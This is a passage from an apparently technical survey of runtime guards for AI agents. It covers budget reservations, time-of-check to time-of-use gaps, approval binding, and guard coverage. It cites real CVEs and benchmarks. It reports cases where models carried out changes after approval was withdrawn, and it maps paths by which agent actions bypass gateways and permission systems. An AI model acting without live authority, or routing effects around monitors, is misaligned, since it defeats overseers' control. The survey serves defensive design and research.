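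The Rust budget and its ownership rules work only within one running program. Agents spread over several servers need a shared reservation service. Khan sketches one but leaves building and testing it to future work.

### When nobody knows whether the call ran

Settling the charge is simple when the call returns a result. But the connection to the payment service may drop after the harness sends a $31 refund and before it gets an answer. If the harness returns the $31 to the budget, it may spend the same money twice. If it keeps the charge, the shop may be counting a refund that no customer received.

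*Agent libOS*, whose early check reads the budget without reserving anything, makes the actual reservation later, in a database record that survives a crash. The full procedure has five steps:

1. The runtime works out exactly what the agent wants to do and to which resource, and rejects requests that can't fit the budget.
2. In a single database transaction, it confirms the agent's authority again, reserves the budget and any limited-use permission, and records the intended action.
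3. Just before contacting the outside service, it rechecks the authority and other facts that may have changed.
4. It classifies the outcome as committed, failed or unknown.
5. It settles the reservation.

Suppose a model call reserves 5,000 tokens. If the call uses 3,200, the agent gets 1,800 back. If the runtime can establish that the call never started, the agent gets back all 5,000. If the call may have run and the runtime has no better measurement, it charges the full 5,000. This may overcharge the agent, but it prevents the agent from spending the same tokens twice.

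The second step confirms the agent's permission and reserves the budget in one transaction, so nobody can withdraw the permission between the two, as they could if the checks were separate. The transaction can't include the outside service, so an accounting error after a payment doesn't undo the payment. The reservation then stays open until the recovery process resolves it.

The budgets in *Agent libOS* also form a hierarchy. The runtime charges each use to the agent responsible and to every agent above it, so an agent can't get round its limit by creating other agents. The budgets cover calls, tokens, bytes and running time but not money. One counted model call may involve several attempts to reach the provider, so the totals don't match the provider's bill.

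### Spending quota and approval together

*Agenra* counts uses instead of dollars, so it has no estimates to settle. It charges an attempt even if the tool fails. Each call must fit within both the user's permissions and a ceiling set by the application, which have separate counters. If the user permits two emails and the application permits one, the monitor refuses the second email.

A reviewer's approval can be used once, and only for the exact call reviewed, including its arguments and the stored results they came from. An agent can't use approval for a $60 refund to issue one for $90. If another check refuses or pauses the call, the approval remains available. Otherwise, the monitor uses up the approval and deducts the quota together before the tool runs, so retrying a failed call takes more quota and a new approval.

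The paper compares this with Dyad, an open-source app builder that gives users their quota back when a message fails. Refunding the quota is fair for free messages, since a failed message is useless. For payments, keeping the charge is safer, because a call that appears to have failed may still have moved the money.

*Agenra* uses Lean, a language for both programs and proofs, for its checks and the proofs about them. The proofs cover selected parts of how the monitor charges permissions, records trusted lookups and uses up approvals. They also cover the rule that certain arguments must come from specific earlier calls. For example, they prove that a report marked as cleaned is a stored result of the cleaning step, but they don't prove that the cleaning removed every secret.

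Other proofs cover changes to the rules, because editing a list of permissions may break a sequence of calls that used to work. On 51 edits written for the evaluation, the checker certified all 21 that kept every old sequence working and none of the 30 that broke one. A certified edit can still be unsafe. For example, raising an email quota from one to two breaks no old sequence, but it lets the agent send a second approved email.

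Several parts remain trusted without proof:

- The Python code translates the rules, passes each call to Lean and has to run exactly the call that Lean approved.
- The Lean compiler and its supporting software have to work correctly.
- The tools have to do only what their descriptions declare.
- Reviewers and content scanners have to judge correctly.

The proofs assume that calls run one at a time. The implementation enforces this with a lock that it holds until it has processed the call's result, so three parallel requests can't all read the same quota. But each running copy of the monitor has its own lock, so the locks don't coordinate two copies on different servers.

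### Where the charge belongs in the order

The system should reserve budget after the permission check and before the action. Reserving it after the check prevents refused calls from using up the budget, as they do in the six-order example, and reserving it before the action prevents parallel calls from overspending.

Reserving money for a refund before a supervisor decides on it can block other refunds, even if the harness can release the reservation later. With $60 in the budget and a $31 refund awaiting approval, the shop would have to turn away a customer who is owed $40. Reserving after the approval avoids this, but the supervisor may then approve a refund the shop can no longer afford. For long waits, reserving afterwards seems better, because an honest customer shouldn't lose a refund to a request that may be fraudulent.

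When the shop uses reservations, it reads the stop flag and the balance, gets permission, reserves the money, reads the stop flag again, pays, and then settles.

Token budgets can't fully follow this order, because the model must use tokens to generate a request before the harness can check whether it is allowed. Even a refund request that the harness refuses uses tokens. The harness should therefore reserve tokens before each model call, and reserve the refund money separately once the refund passes the permission check.

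An agent that keeps making forbidden requests should still face a limit, but that limit can be separate from the refund budget. *Containing the Autonomous Operator* (2026) describes a design for agents that manage computer clusters, with separate budgets for tool calls, changes, tokens and spending. The design also includes a circuit breaker, a switch that trips after repeated refusals. In the shop, a breaker could stop an agent after its fifth attempt to refund a stranger's card, without reducing the day's refund budget.

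### Retries and resumed runs

A retry after a lost confirmation can pay the customer twice, as in the LangChain example, or pay once but charge the budget twice. If the payment service detects a repeated request for a $31 refund but the budget check doesn't, the budget is charged $62 for a single $31 payment.

The usual way to keep a retry from repeating an action is an idempotency key, an identifier that stays the same on every attempt so that the receiving service can recognize a repeat. The budget should use the same key, so that the first attempt opens a reservation and later attempts reuse it. If the service recognizes the key, a retried refund is issued once and charged to the budget once.

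*Agent libOS* gives each action one identity and doesn't blindly repeat an action whose outcome is unknown. A timeout or crash doesn't count as proof that nothing happened. If the outside service can supply a receipt, and someone has set up a way to look it up, the runtime can use it to determine the outcome. Otherwise the outcome stays unknown, and a task that depends on it waits for a person. In each of six tests that crashed the program at different points, the runtime contacted the outside service no more than once. The paper doesn't claim that every action happens exactly once, since that also depends on the service.

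After a crash, *Agent libOS* determines what happened to outside actions before it clears old reservations of limited-use permissions. If it finds that an action never started, it may be able to give the permission back. Clearing the reservations first would lose that permission for good.

Resuming from a saved state can also restore money that the agent has already spent. Suppose the harness saves the agent's state with $60 in the budget, the agent pays a $31 refund, and someone then restores the saved state. If that state includes the balance, the agent has $60 again instead of $29. *Agent libOS* avoids this when it creates a new agent from a saved one by reserving the new agent's budget against its parent's current balance. It also drops limited-use permissions from the copy. LangGraph could cause the opposite error, charging the budget twice for one action. In the tests of stop controls,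 it repeated completed actions when it resumed after a pause, and a charge written into the same step could repeat too.

Retry loops need a separate limit because a money budget stops them only after the money is spent. *Trust Is Not a Score* (2026) proposes a retry budget for each action the agent attempts. Every recoverable failure uses one retry, whatever it cost. When none are left, the agent can only pass the problem to a person, postpone the action or stop.

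## When what was checked is not what runs

A reservation keeps refund money in place between the budget check and the payment. Most other facts that a check relies on can still change during that time. While a refund waits, someone can change the card on the customer's account, edit the order or withdraw the approval. A harness that relies on the earlier check then pays a refund nobody approved. Security researchers call the interval between checking something and using it the time-of-check to time-of-use (TOCTOU) gap.

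### A problem from operating systems

*Atomicity for Agents* (Jiang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes the classic version of this problem. On a Unix-style system, a privileged program checks whether it should access a file and then opens the file by name. Between the two steps, someone who can change the folder's contents can make that name point to another file, so that the program opens a file it never checked.

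Operating systems have good remedies for this. A program can look up the name once and keep hold of the file itself, so later changes to the name have no effect. Some system calls also combine the check and the use in one indivisible step.

Jiang and colleagues carry the definition over to agents that operate a web browser. Let a be the agent's action, s_c the state of the page at the check, and s_u its state at the use. Bind(a, s) is whatever the action refers to in state s. The gap causes a fault when

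Bind(a, s_c) ≠ Bind(a, s_u).

In the shop, the action might be "refund $60 to the card on file". If the card on file changes from the customer's to a stranger's between the check and the payment, the stranger gets the money, even though the wording of the action is the same. The formula doesn't cover a withdrawn approval, which makes the check just as out of date without changing the action's target.

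### Why agents widen the gap

In an ordinary program, the check and the use may be only a few instructions apart. In an agent, a language model runs between them, and it takes time to read one result and choose the next call. *Mind the Gap* (Lilienthal and Hong, 2025) measured an average of 1.77 seconds between two calls where the second depended on the first. Jiang and colleagues put one reasoning step of a browser agent at 5 to 15 seconds.

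Other delays are much longer. A supervisor may take an hour to approve a refund, a queue may hold it until that night, and a developer who tells a coding agent to trust a project may not be asked again for months.

The model also works from text that doesn't update. If it reads at 10:00 that nobody has refunded an order, that line stays in its conversation even after a person refunds it at 10:05.

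Researchers have only recently begun to study the time-of-check to time-of-use gap. *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (Rashidi, 2026) sorts 39 papers from 2023 to 2026 on the boundary between agents and the machines they run on. Only two are mainly about this gap.

### What the first benchmark measured

Lilienthal and Hong built their benchmark from AgentDojo, which supplies simulated banking, Slack, travel and office environments. They removed the prompt injection tasks and those with fewer than two tool calls, which left 66. They labeled a task vulnerable if one call reads something and a later call assumes it hasn't changed. 56 of the 66 tasks met this definition, though the labels don't show that an attack would succeed.

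They tried three countermeasures:

- **Prompt rewriting** rephrases the user's request to discourage plans that check first and act later. It reduced the number of vulnerable plans from 55 to 53.
- **State integrity monitoring** looks for risky sequences. GPT-4o reads the tool descriptions and labels every pair of tools that could form a check and a dependent use. The monitor then halts the agent before it completes such a pair. It caught 25% of the vulnerable sequences in the benchmark's reference solutions, but only 14% in the plans the agent made itself.
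- **Tool fusing** joins a risky pair into one tool, so the model no longer deliberates between the two calls. In the Slack environment this cut the average gap from 1.70 to 0.07 seconds.

With all three in place, the share of executed runs containing a vulnerability fell from 12% to 8%. If each of the 66 tasks ran once, that is a drop from about eight runs to five, which is too small to support a firm conclusion. The 12% is also hard to reconcile with 55 of the 66 plans being vulnerable. A monitor that catches 14% of those 55 plans would flag about eight, or 12% of all 66, so the figure may count only the runs the monitor flagged.

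Of the countermeasures, only removing the model's thinking time had a large effect, and that doesn't depend on how capable the model is. Rewording the request did almost nothing, because a task like "read the bill and pay it" requires a check followed by a use however the user phrases it. The monitor did poorly because a tool's description doesn't show whether a particular call depends on an earlier one.

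Fusing steps limits what the guard can check, though. If the shop fuses "look up the order" and "pay the refund", the guard receives one call before either step runs, so it can't check the refund against the order. The developer then has to put the permission check inside the fused tool.

### Ten browser agents

Jiang and colleagues tested ten open-source browser agents on nine constructed pages and five real websites. The pages changed after the agent looked at them but before it acted. On some, the layout changed, for example when a subscription box opened where the agent was about to click. On others, a value changed, such as a ticket price that rose from $500 to $700 when the agent had been told to pay at most $600. On the rest, something expired, such as a one-time password.

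Seven of the ten agents were vulnerable in all 14 cases. The other three withstood the five layout changes because they clicked on a page element rather than a screen position, so the click followed the button when it moved. This didn't help when the button stayed in place but the price beside it changed. All ten agents were vulnerable to every changed value and expired step.

The researchers then added a check to one of the agents. While the model is computing its next action, browser functions record any change to the page's content or layout. Just before the agent acts, the software reads this record and, if anything has changed, cancels the action and alerts the user. The check stopped every failure over ten runs of each case, while telling the model to watch out for changing pages stopped none. It added less than 0.05 seconds per step.

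A validator that cancels an action whenever something on the page changes is bound to do well on pages that all change. On ordinary websites, it can also cancel actions because an advertisement refreshed. Jiang and colleagues acknowledge these needless interruptions, which would matter a lot to anyone using such an agent on a news site.

### OpenClaw looked up a folder twice

Products have had the same problem. *Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) collects 17 security advisories for fixed flaws in Cursor, Claude Code and the open-source agent OpenClaw. In five, something changed between approval and execution, such as the contents of a script. In the other twelve, nothing changed, but the approval had never covered what the product ran. In one of these, the user approved a command without seeing all its arguments. Thirteen of the 17 advisories concern OpenClaw,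 so the collection can't show how common such flaws are across products.

GCVE's *OpenClaw's system.run approval TOCTOU via mutable symlink cwd target on node host* (2026), a database copy of the official advisory, describes one of the five. When a person approved a command, OpenClaw's gateway compared the working directory with the approved one as text. The machine that ran the command later looked up the directory again. If the path was a symbolic link (a file-system entry that points to another location), its target could have changed by then, and the command could run in a folder nobody had approved.

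Version 2026.2.25 rejected symbolic links as working directories for approved commands. It also resolved paths to programs before starting them and tied each approval to the exact command and arguments.

That fix wasn't enough, because a folder higher up in the path could also be a link. GCVE's *OpenClaw* (2026) records the next fix, in version 2026.2.26. OpenClaw now fixes the command and the resolved directory in a plan at approval time, and later steps have to use those values. It also rejects paths whose parent folders include a changeable link. The second fix is better because it removes the second lookup, while the first only blocked one way the two lookups could differ.

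### A deny rule that matched only the name

According to NVD's *CVE-2026-25724 Detail* (2026), versions of Claude Code before 2.1.7 didn't strictly enforce a file's deny rule when the agent reached the file through a symbolic link. The rule matched the denied file's name, but the agent was opening a link with another name. Version 2.1.7 fixed this, and GitLab's *Claude Code has Permission Deny Bypass Through Symbolic Links* (2026) notes that users with automatic updates received the fix.

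This problem is closely related to the time-of-check to time-of-use gap, because in both cases the check examines a name and the action uses whatever that name points to. Here, though, the link may have existed all along, so nothing has to change between check and use.

Anthropic had already fixed this kind of flaw once. GCVE's *Claude Code* (2025) describes deny rules that failed to account for links before version 1.0.120. Either the first fix missed some cases or a later change undid it. GitHub, which issued the record for the 2026 flaw, scored its severity at 2.3 out of 10, while GitLab's database gives 7.5. The higher score seems fairer for someone who relied on a deny rule to protect a file of passwords.

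### Trust that outlasts what the user trusted

Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex CLI and Google's Gemini CLI ask users whether they trust a project folder before loading its configuration, which can include files that start programs on the user's computer. The security company Mindgard found that once a user has said yes, later changes to these files take effect without another prompt. A colleague who joins the project months later can therefore change what runs under the original approval.

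Mindgard's *Approve Once, Exploit Forever* says that it reported this to all three companies in February 2026, and that all three closed the report without treating it as a vulnerability. Their reasons, as Mindgard gives them, were:

- **Anthropic** holds that trusting a workspace includes trusting its future contents, and expects users to catch bad changes through code review.
- **OpenAI** pointed out that the user had already trusted the project. It also worried that repeated questions would tire people into approving everything, especially if several tools asked about the same change.
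- **Google** said that the behavior was intended, with trust attached to the folder.

Mindgard replies that users can't tell from the dialog that they are approving every future change by every future contributor. It adds that a reviewer can easily miss one altered line in a large change, and that these files change so seldom that an extra prompt would rarely appear.

The vendors have a reasonable point, since someone who can change a project's configuration can usually also change its code and tests, which the agent will run too. But a changed configuration can start a program as soon as the agent opens, before the developer has asked for anything. Asking the developer an occasional extra question seems worthwhile to avoid that.

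Asking for approval again after a change has precedent. Cursor used to approve an external tool server by its name, so the approval stayed valid even if the command run under that name changed. Mindgard reports that Cursor fixed this within 13 days in 2025, and that Microsoft's VS Code asks users to confirm a server again when its configuration changes.

Claude Code has also had the opposite fault, where code ran before the check. Rashidi describes CVE-2025-59536, a vulnerability that let versions before 1.0.111 run a project's code before the user had answered the trust question.

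### Resolve names before checking them

The first remedy is to replace each name with the thing it refers to, check that thing, and pass it on. For the deny rule, this means following the link and matching the rule against the file it leads to.

GitLab's *OpenClaw* (2026) describes approvals that recorded a command's short name but not which program it referred to. The computer finds the program by searching a list of folders, so changing the list after approval could make the same name start a different program. Santos-Grueiro summarizes the fix as requiring that the name still refer to the approved program.

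In the shop, the harness should replace "the card on file" with a particular card's identifier before the permission check, then send that identifier to the payment service. If it checks the identifier but sends "the card on file", it repeats OpenClaw's mistake, because the payment service looks up the card again and may find a different one.

### Tie the approval to the exact action

An approval should also become invalid if any relevant part of the action changes. Software usually detects such changes with a hash, a short fingerprint calculated from the data. Changing the data almost certainly changes the hash, so the software can compare hashes instead of all the data.

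Fatmi (2026), in *Faramesh*, describes a control layer built this way. It handles each action in four steps:

1. It rewrites the agent's request in a standard form, so that two requests that differ only in the order of their fields come out the same.
2. It calculates a hash of the result.
3. It decides on the action, and records the hash together with the version of the policy and a fingerprint of the system's state.
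4. It issues a signed approval containing these values. The software that runs the tools accepts an action only with a matching approval.

If the agent changes the amount of a refund, the hash no longer matches. If the shop lowers its refund limit after the approval, the policy version no longer matches, and the request needs a new decision.

In tests on one computer, a decision took a median of 2.24 milliseconds, and none of 10,000 attempts to reuse an approval for a different action succeeded. Fatmi defines coverage as the share of attempts that didn't execute without a valid approval, and reports 0.9993 in normal operation. Taken literally, this means seven attempts in 10,000 did execute without one. Fatmi attributes this to faults and malformed requests that the test deliberately injected, but a layer meant to be impossible to bypass should stop those too.

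A hash can reveal changes only in the data it covers. GitLab records an OpenClaw flaw in which a script's contents could change after a person approved running it, even though the command stayed identical. Version 2026.3.8 fixed this by comparing the script with a snapshot taken at approval. Mindgard proposes a similar check for project trust, which would hash the configuration files and everything they refer to, and show the user what changed if the hash differs at the next start.

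Putting too much into the hash causes needless refusals. If the shop ties a refund approval to the entire customer record, correcting the customer's phone number cancels the approval. In Santos-Grueiro's test with three services, approvals tied to a counter for the whole service failed in nine harmless cases, while approvals tied only to the facts behind each action worked in all nine. Developers therefore have to decide which facts an approval depends on. For a refund, those are probably the order, the amount, the card and the refund rules.

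### Let approvals expire and work only once

Even an exact approval becomes less trustworthy with age. If a supervisor approves a $400 refund on Monday and the agent makes the payment on Friday, the supervisor may have learned something on Wednesday that nobody thought to include in the hash. An expiry time limits the period in which this can happen.

An approval should also work only once, as it does in *Agenra*. Faramesh enforces this with a record for each hash. In one test, 64 workers submitted a million copies of the same request, and the action never ran twice. But this method treats identical requests as the same action, which isn't always right. If a customer bought two $60 kettles and both arrived cracked, the second refund request may look exactly like the first. Each call needs a distinguishing detail, such as the number of the item on the order.

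Choosing the expiry time is a trade-off. Santos-Grueiro measured single-use approvals with different lifetimes, using 16 workers that wrote to separate records. When the workers shared one process, the median time between receiving an approval and using it was 342 milliseconds, so almost none of the writes finished within a 100-millisecond lifetime. When each worker had its own process, at least 95.5% finished in time on average, and a 300-millisecond lifetime raised this to more than 99%. Developers should therefore measure how long the last step takes under load before setting the limit.

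An approval that expires too soon can also trap an agent in a loop. Jiang and colleagues warn that an agent whose reasoning takes longer than a one-time password lasts may fail, retry and fail again. Similarly, a refund agent could keep asking its supervisor for new approvals if each one expires before it acts.

According to Anthropic's documentation, a Claude Code user can approve an action once or choose not to be asked again. For a shell command, the second choice saves a rule that also applies to future sessions in the same repository; for file edits, it lasts only until the session ends. Claude Code offers the second choice only when the prompt can show everything it would allow. This helps prevent users from approving more than they were shown, but it doesn't make saved rules expire.

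### Check again as the action takes effect

An expiry time shortens the gap but doesn't close it, because the facts can change before the time is up. The next remedy is to repeat the check at the last possible moment. Santos-Grueiro calls this commit-time authorization, after the "commit", the point at which a change becomes permanent. At that point, five things must hold:

- Someone has granted permission, and the grant is still live.
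- The facts behind the grant are still true.
- Any steps that had to come first are complete.
- The action about to take effect is exactly the one approved.
- Nobody has canceled the task or branch of work that the action belongs to.

All five must hold for the same approval. Suppose one supervisor approves a refund, and the order then changes. A second supervisor approves a refund for the new version but withdraws the approval a minute later. If a guard checks separately whether any approval is live and whether any approval matches the current order, both checks pass. The first supervisor's approval is live and the second's matches the order, but no live approval covers the current order. Santos-Grueiro constructed this case and found no real incident like it.

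The check and the change must also form one atomic step. Santos-Grueiro tested this with two separate services, one holding approvals and the other holding support tickets. Five models each prepared changes to a ticket, and the experimenters then withdrew the approval at different moments. The outcome depended only on the defense and the moment, and was the same in all 15 runs of each combination:

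| What happened to the approval | No check | Check only that the ticket is unchanged | Recheck everything, then write | Single-use approval consumed with the write |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Still valid | Change made | Change made | Change made | Change made |
| Withdrawn before the last check | Made without authority | Made without authority | Refused | Refused |
| Withdrawn after the last check | Made without authority | Made without authority | Made without authority | Refused |
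| Withdrawn, but another valid one exists | Change made | Change made | Change made | Change made |

The third row shows the difference between checking late and checking atomically. The recheck read both services just before the write, but the change still went through if its approval was withdrawn right after that. In the last column, the approval service issued a short-lived approval for that one change, and the ticket service used it up in the same step as the write. The extra checking took less than a millisecond on average, in a process that took about 50 milliseconds.

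Sometimes an agent's own actions make an approval out of date. LangChain pauses for approval and then runs the approved calls without checking whether the facts have changed. In one of Santos-Grueiro's tests with LangChain, all five models requested two changes to the same ticket at once, and a person approved both. The first change altered the ticket, so the second approval no longer matched it, but LangChain still made the second change. In the shop, a supervisor might similarly approve two $40 refunds on a $60 order after checking each against the full $60.

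### Telling the agent about the change

An alternative is to tell the agent when its approval is no longer valid and let it decide what to do. Santos-Grueiro tested this on 18 tasks, with instructions that permitted a change only while its approval and conditions still held. Each model had 36 runs in which the approval or a condition was lost partway through. Without a notice, GPT-5.6 Sol completed the task without authority in 25 runs and Claude Sonnet 5.5 in 30. With a notice, they did so in 1 run and 0 runs. For Qwen2.5-7B, a much smaller model, the number fell only from 26 to 15, mostly because it sent the change together with the preparation, before any notice could reach it.

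Current models respond well to a notice that arrives in time. But an approval can always disappear after the model's last turn, and then only the software making the change can stop that change.

A late refusal doesn't have to waste the agent's work. In another test, three models fixed software bugs and tried to publish the result after someone had silently withdrawn permission to publish to production. All 12 runs without a permission check published to production anyway. With the check, none of the 12 did, and 11 published instead to a staging area that the instructions named as an approved fallback.

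Ordinary scores can miss this problem. On three customer service tasks from τ-bench, agents changed accounts after the customer had withdrawn permission, but they still received full credit because the official scoring is based only on the final state of the database.

### Hold the effect until the evidence is in

*Kairos* delays the action, whereas the remedies so far move the check closer to it. It runs the agent in a virtual machine and holds effects at the machine's boundary, whether they come from a tool call or from a script the agent wrote. A policy immediately releases or refuses the clear cases. For the rest, the agent keeps working while the decision is pending, and a language model or a person decides before anything becomes irreversible.

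How *Kairos* holds an effect depends on what the agent needs next:

- It makes file changes on a copy that only the agent can see, and applies or discards them later.
- It holds back a request to an outside service if the agent only needs to hear that it succeeded. In the meantime, the agent gets a stand-in reply.
- If the agent needs the real answer, as when it fetches a web page, the decision has to come before the request goes out.

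The delay helps because an attack often looks harmless at first. In the paper's example, a web guide leads a coding agent to install a script that runs whenever someone saves a version of the code. Many projects have such scripts, so *Kairos* holds the change. When the script runs inside the virtual machine and tries to send out a secret key, the policy blocks the request, and the reviewing model discards the script.

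On AgentDojo, *Kairos* cut the success rate of attacks from 47.0% to 2.7%, while the agent completed 85.1% of ordinary tasks, compared with 82.7% without the defense. A stricter version that refused every unclear effect completed only 42.7% of tasks, and any gain in safety was within the variation between runs. This suggests that much of the usual drop in completed tasks under a strict guard comes from having to decide too early. The reviewing model remains a weak point because an attacker may manipulate it through the untrusted text it reads, so *Kairos* uses it only for cases that the policy leaves open.

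At the shop, *Kairos* could hold a suspicious refund and give the agent a stand-in reply that the payment succeeded. The agent might then try to email the customer that the money is coming. Once *Kairos* has deferred one effect, it holds later ones too, so the email would wait with the refund. This avoids the sibling leak that Khan found in agent frameworks.

Holding an effect lengthens the time-of-check to time-of-use gap for every other check. If *Kairos* holds a refund for an hour, the customer may change cards in the meantime. The refund should therefore go through the same final check on release as any other payment.

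### Check edited calls again

Some changes to a call are deliberate. A supervisor may reduce a $90 refund to $60, or a guard may fill in a missing currency. Either way, the call that runs differs from the one checked earlier.

A call needs to be rechecked after a supervisor edits it, even though a person has just looked at it. A supervisor lowering $90 to $60 could type $600 by mistake, and the rule that would have caught this ran on the original $90. If the budget check reserved $90, that reservation won't cover a larger amount either. When software edits the call after the supervisor approves it, the supervisor has to see it again, because the approval was for a different version.

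If each approval is tied to a hash of the call, an edited call must go back through the checks, because its hash no longer matches the approved one. In Santos-Grueiro's LangChain tests, calls that a reviewer had edited still ran, because the approval covered the edited version.

To avoid repeating the checks after each edit, the harness should make all automatic edits first, then run the checks, and allow no edits after the last check.

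### What can still change after the last look

A check can be atomic with an action only if the system that performs the action takes part in the check. Many web services support this through conditional requests, in which the caller states which version of a record it has seen and the service changes the record only if that version is still current. This protects the record but not an approval stored elsewhere, as the second column of results in the ticket test shows.

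When two services hold the facts, Santos-Grueiro's single-use approval limits the problem without removing it. If an approval lasts for a time τ and each service's clock is accurate to within ε, the action takes place at most τ + 2ε after the approval service issued it. For a one-second approval and clocks accurate to a millisecond, the limit is 1.002 seconds. A supervisor who withdraws permission during that time is too late. For withdrawal to take effect immediately, the two services would have to coordinate every payment or be able to cancel an approval already issued.

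Some systems, such as web browsers, can't freeze their state while an agent checks it and acts. Jiang and colleagues' validator therefore leaves a gap of about 0.13 seconds between checking a page and clicking on it. This is much shorter than the ten seconds spent planning, and an attacker would struggle to hit it because the model's thinking time varies. Jiang and colleagues suggest that browsers could briefly freeze the page, or accept a click together with a condition that must still hold when the click happens.

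Another suggestion is to have a model examine the result afterwards and recover if something went wrong. This adds a model call to every step, and the model may misjudge the result. It also works only for reversible actions.

Finally, some facts aren't in any system the shop can query. Just after the harness's last check, the customer's bank may reverse the original $60 charge because the customer complained there too. The refund still goes out as approved, and the customer gets the money twice. No check before the payment could have found this, so the shop has to compare its refunds with the bank's records afterwards and ask for the $60 back.

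## Which actions reach the guard at all

These remedies work only on actions that pass through the harness's checks. Suppose the shop's developer also lets the assistant run scripts to sort order files, and one script contacts the payment service directly. The harness checks the request to run the script but never receives a refund request. A $900 refund can then go to a stranger's card after the manager has pressed stop, and the refund budget doesn't change. This can happen under all six orders of the halt, permission and budget checks, because none of them examines the refund.

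Better checks can't stop harmful actions that never reach the guards. If a share c of harmful actions reaches the guards, and the guards stop a share d of those, the system stops c × d of all harmful actions. For example, if 80% reach the guards and the guards stop 90% of those, the system stops 72%. Perfect checks in the best order would raise this to 80%, and raising it further would require a larger share of harmful actions to reach the guards.

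The guard's own records contain only the actions that reached it, so they don't show which actions bypassed it. *Metis* (2026), which describes a runtime for agents, points out that an agent can often produce the same effect through tools with different checks, and concludes that a guard should report which paths it covers. Toyoda and colleagues built guardscope, published in November 2026, to measure this coverage.

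### Fifteen paths from the model to an effect

Toyoda and colleagues list 15 paths by which a model's output can lead to an effect. They fall into five broad groups:

- **Inside the harness:** The harness can run a function that changes only its own memory, such as one that adds up a customer's refunds. Its code can also read files, write files or open connections directly. Some harnesses act on the model's ordinary text without a tool call, as the coding tool Aider does when it turns a reply into file edits.
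- **Other programs:** The harness can start a program and wait for it to finish, start one that keeps running after the tool call returns, or give a job to a scheduler that runs it later.
- **Network connections:** The harness or a program it started can connect directly to an outside service. It can also contact a helper on the same machine, such as a local database, that acts on the request or passes it on.
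- **Tool servers:** These are separate programs that offer tools to agents. The harness can call one over HTTP (the protocol of the web), through pipes to a program on the same machine, or through another local channel. A function inside the harness can also make such a call as part of its own work. Some requests to a tool server aren't tool calls, such as a request to read a document, and a tool server can also send requests back to the harness.
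- **Other agents:** The harness can hand part of the task to a sub-agent.

The researchers compiled the list of fifteen paths from real harnesses, in discussion with two AI models. There is no proof that the list is complete, so there may be other paths.

### Eight places to put a control

They then compare eight placements for a control:

1. No control.
2. A plain gateway between the harness and its HTTP tool servers.
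3. A gateway with a network filter that blocks direct outbound connections.
4. A gateway with the same filter that also handles all calls to local tool servers.
5. The harness's own permission system.
6. The permission system together with a gateway.
7. A policy engine inside the harness, which checks the arguments of each tool call.
8. The kernel, the core of the operating system, which other programs need in order to open files, start processes or use the network.

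The table gives the outcomes Toyoda and colleagues derived for four of these placements. "Depends" means that the outcome varies with the system's setup.

| Path | Plain gateway | Gateway for all tool servers, with filter | Harness permissions | Kernel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Function that changes only memory | Bypassed | Bypassed | Checked | Bypassed |
| Harness's own file and network operations | Bypassed | Bypassed | Bypassed | Checked |
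| Model's text acted on without a tool call | Bypassed | Depends | Bypassed | Checked |
| Program that finishes within the call | Bypassed | Bypassed | Checked | Checked |
| Program that keeps running | Bypassed | Bypassed | Bypassed | Checked |
| Job given to a scheduler | Bypassed | Bypassed | Bypassed | Depends |
| Direct connection to an outside service | Bypassed | Prevented | Bypassed | Checked |
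| Helper on the same machine | Bypassed | Bypassed | Bypassed | Checked |
| HTTP tool server | Checked | Checked | Checked | Checked |
| Local tool server, through pipes | Bypassed | Checked | Checked | Checked |
| Local tool server, through another channel | Bypassed | Checked | Checked | Checked |
| Tool server called by a function in the harness | Depends | Depends | Bypassed | Checked |
| Request to a tool server that isn't a tool call | Depends | Depends | Bypassed | Checked |
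| Request from a tool server to the harness | Bypassed | Bypassed | Bypassed | Checked |
| Sub-agent | Depends | Depends | Depends | Checked |

A plain gateway checks one path unconditionally, the harness's permission system checks five, and a control in the kernel checks 13. The policy engine has the same outcomes as the permission system alone, as does the permission system combined with a gateway.

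Five paths bypass every guard placed outside the kernel: the harness's own file and network operations, programs that keep running, scheduled jobs, helpers on the same machine, and requests from a tool server. A guard in the kernel always checks four of these, but it checks a scheduled job only if the job, when it runs, passes a point that the guard monitors.

When an agent runs a script that finishes within the call, the permission system checks only the command that starts it, not the script's individual actions. If the script connects to the payment service, that connection takes a separate path, which the permission system doesn't check.

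One of the derived outcomes looks too pessimistic. Toyoda and colleagues mark the harness's own operations as bypassing its permissions, and give Claude Code's tools for reading and editing files as an example. But according to Anthropic, Claude Code's permission rules apply to these tools. The outcome probably depends on whether a harness handles its file operations as tool calls.

The kernel covers the most paths but has the least information about each action. A gateway can read a refund request, including the amount. A kernel record might show that a process connected to the payment service's address, but not the amount or which tool made the request. Kernel records also mix the agent's activity with that of unrelated programs. The shop could therefore use a kernel control to stop scripts from contacting the payment service, but not to enforce its $100 limit.

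Most existing products place the guard where fewer of the agent's actions reach it. Gateways were the largest group in a classification of several dozen systems, and the researchers found only one kernel control they could use in their tests.

### How kernel records settle what happened

To find the actions that a control missed, guardscope compares the control's decisions with a separate record from Tracee, a sensor that observes events in the kernel. Each test has four steps:

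1. guardscope sets up the harness and the control, and confirms that the control is working.
2. It makes the harness carry out 15 fixed actions. No language model takes part, so every run has the same actions.
3. It collects the control's decisions and the kernel's events.
4. It matches them, using identifiers attached to the requests. If an action left no decision, guardscope recognizes its kernel event by the target, such as a particular file or address chosen in advance.

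In guardscope, an action counts as checked if it crossed an enforcement point, whether the control allowed or refused it. It counts as bypassed if it crossed no enforcement point and nothing blocked it, and as prevented if something outside the policy, such as a network filter, blocked it. If the evidence doesn't show which of these happened, guardscope labels the outcome indeterminate.

guardscope doesn't take a refusal at face value either. It confirms one only if the kernel record has no trace of the refused action. This would expose a control that reports blocking a refund while the payment goes through.

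### What the controls checked in practice

Toyoda and colleagues tested all eight placements with Pi, an agent harness, and repeated the plain gateway test with OpenClaw. The main gateway was part of Microsoft's Agent Governance Toolkit. Seven of the 15 actions were tool calls. The other eight wrote files, started processes, connected directly to the network or accessed credentials.

| Placement | Seven tool calls | Eight other actions |
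|---|---|---|
| Plain gateway | HTTP calls checked, local calls bypassed | 8 bypassed |
| Gateway with filter | HTTP calls checked, local calls bypassed | 2 prevented, 6 bypassed |
| Gateway for all tool servers, with filter | 7 checked | 2 prevented, 6 bypassed |
| Harness permissions, alone or with a gateway | 7 checked | 8 bypassed |
| Policy engine inside the harness | 7 checked | 8 bypassed |
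| Kernel control | 7 bypassed | 7 checked, 1 bypassed |

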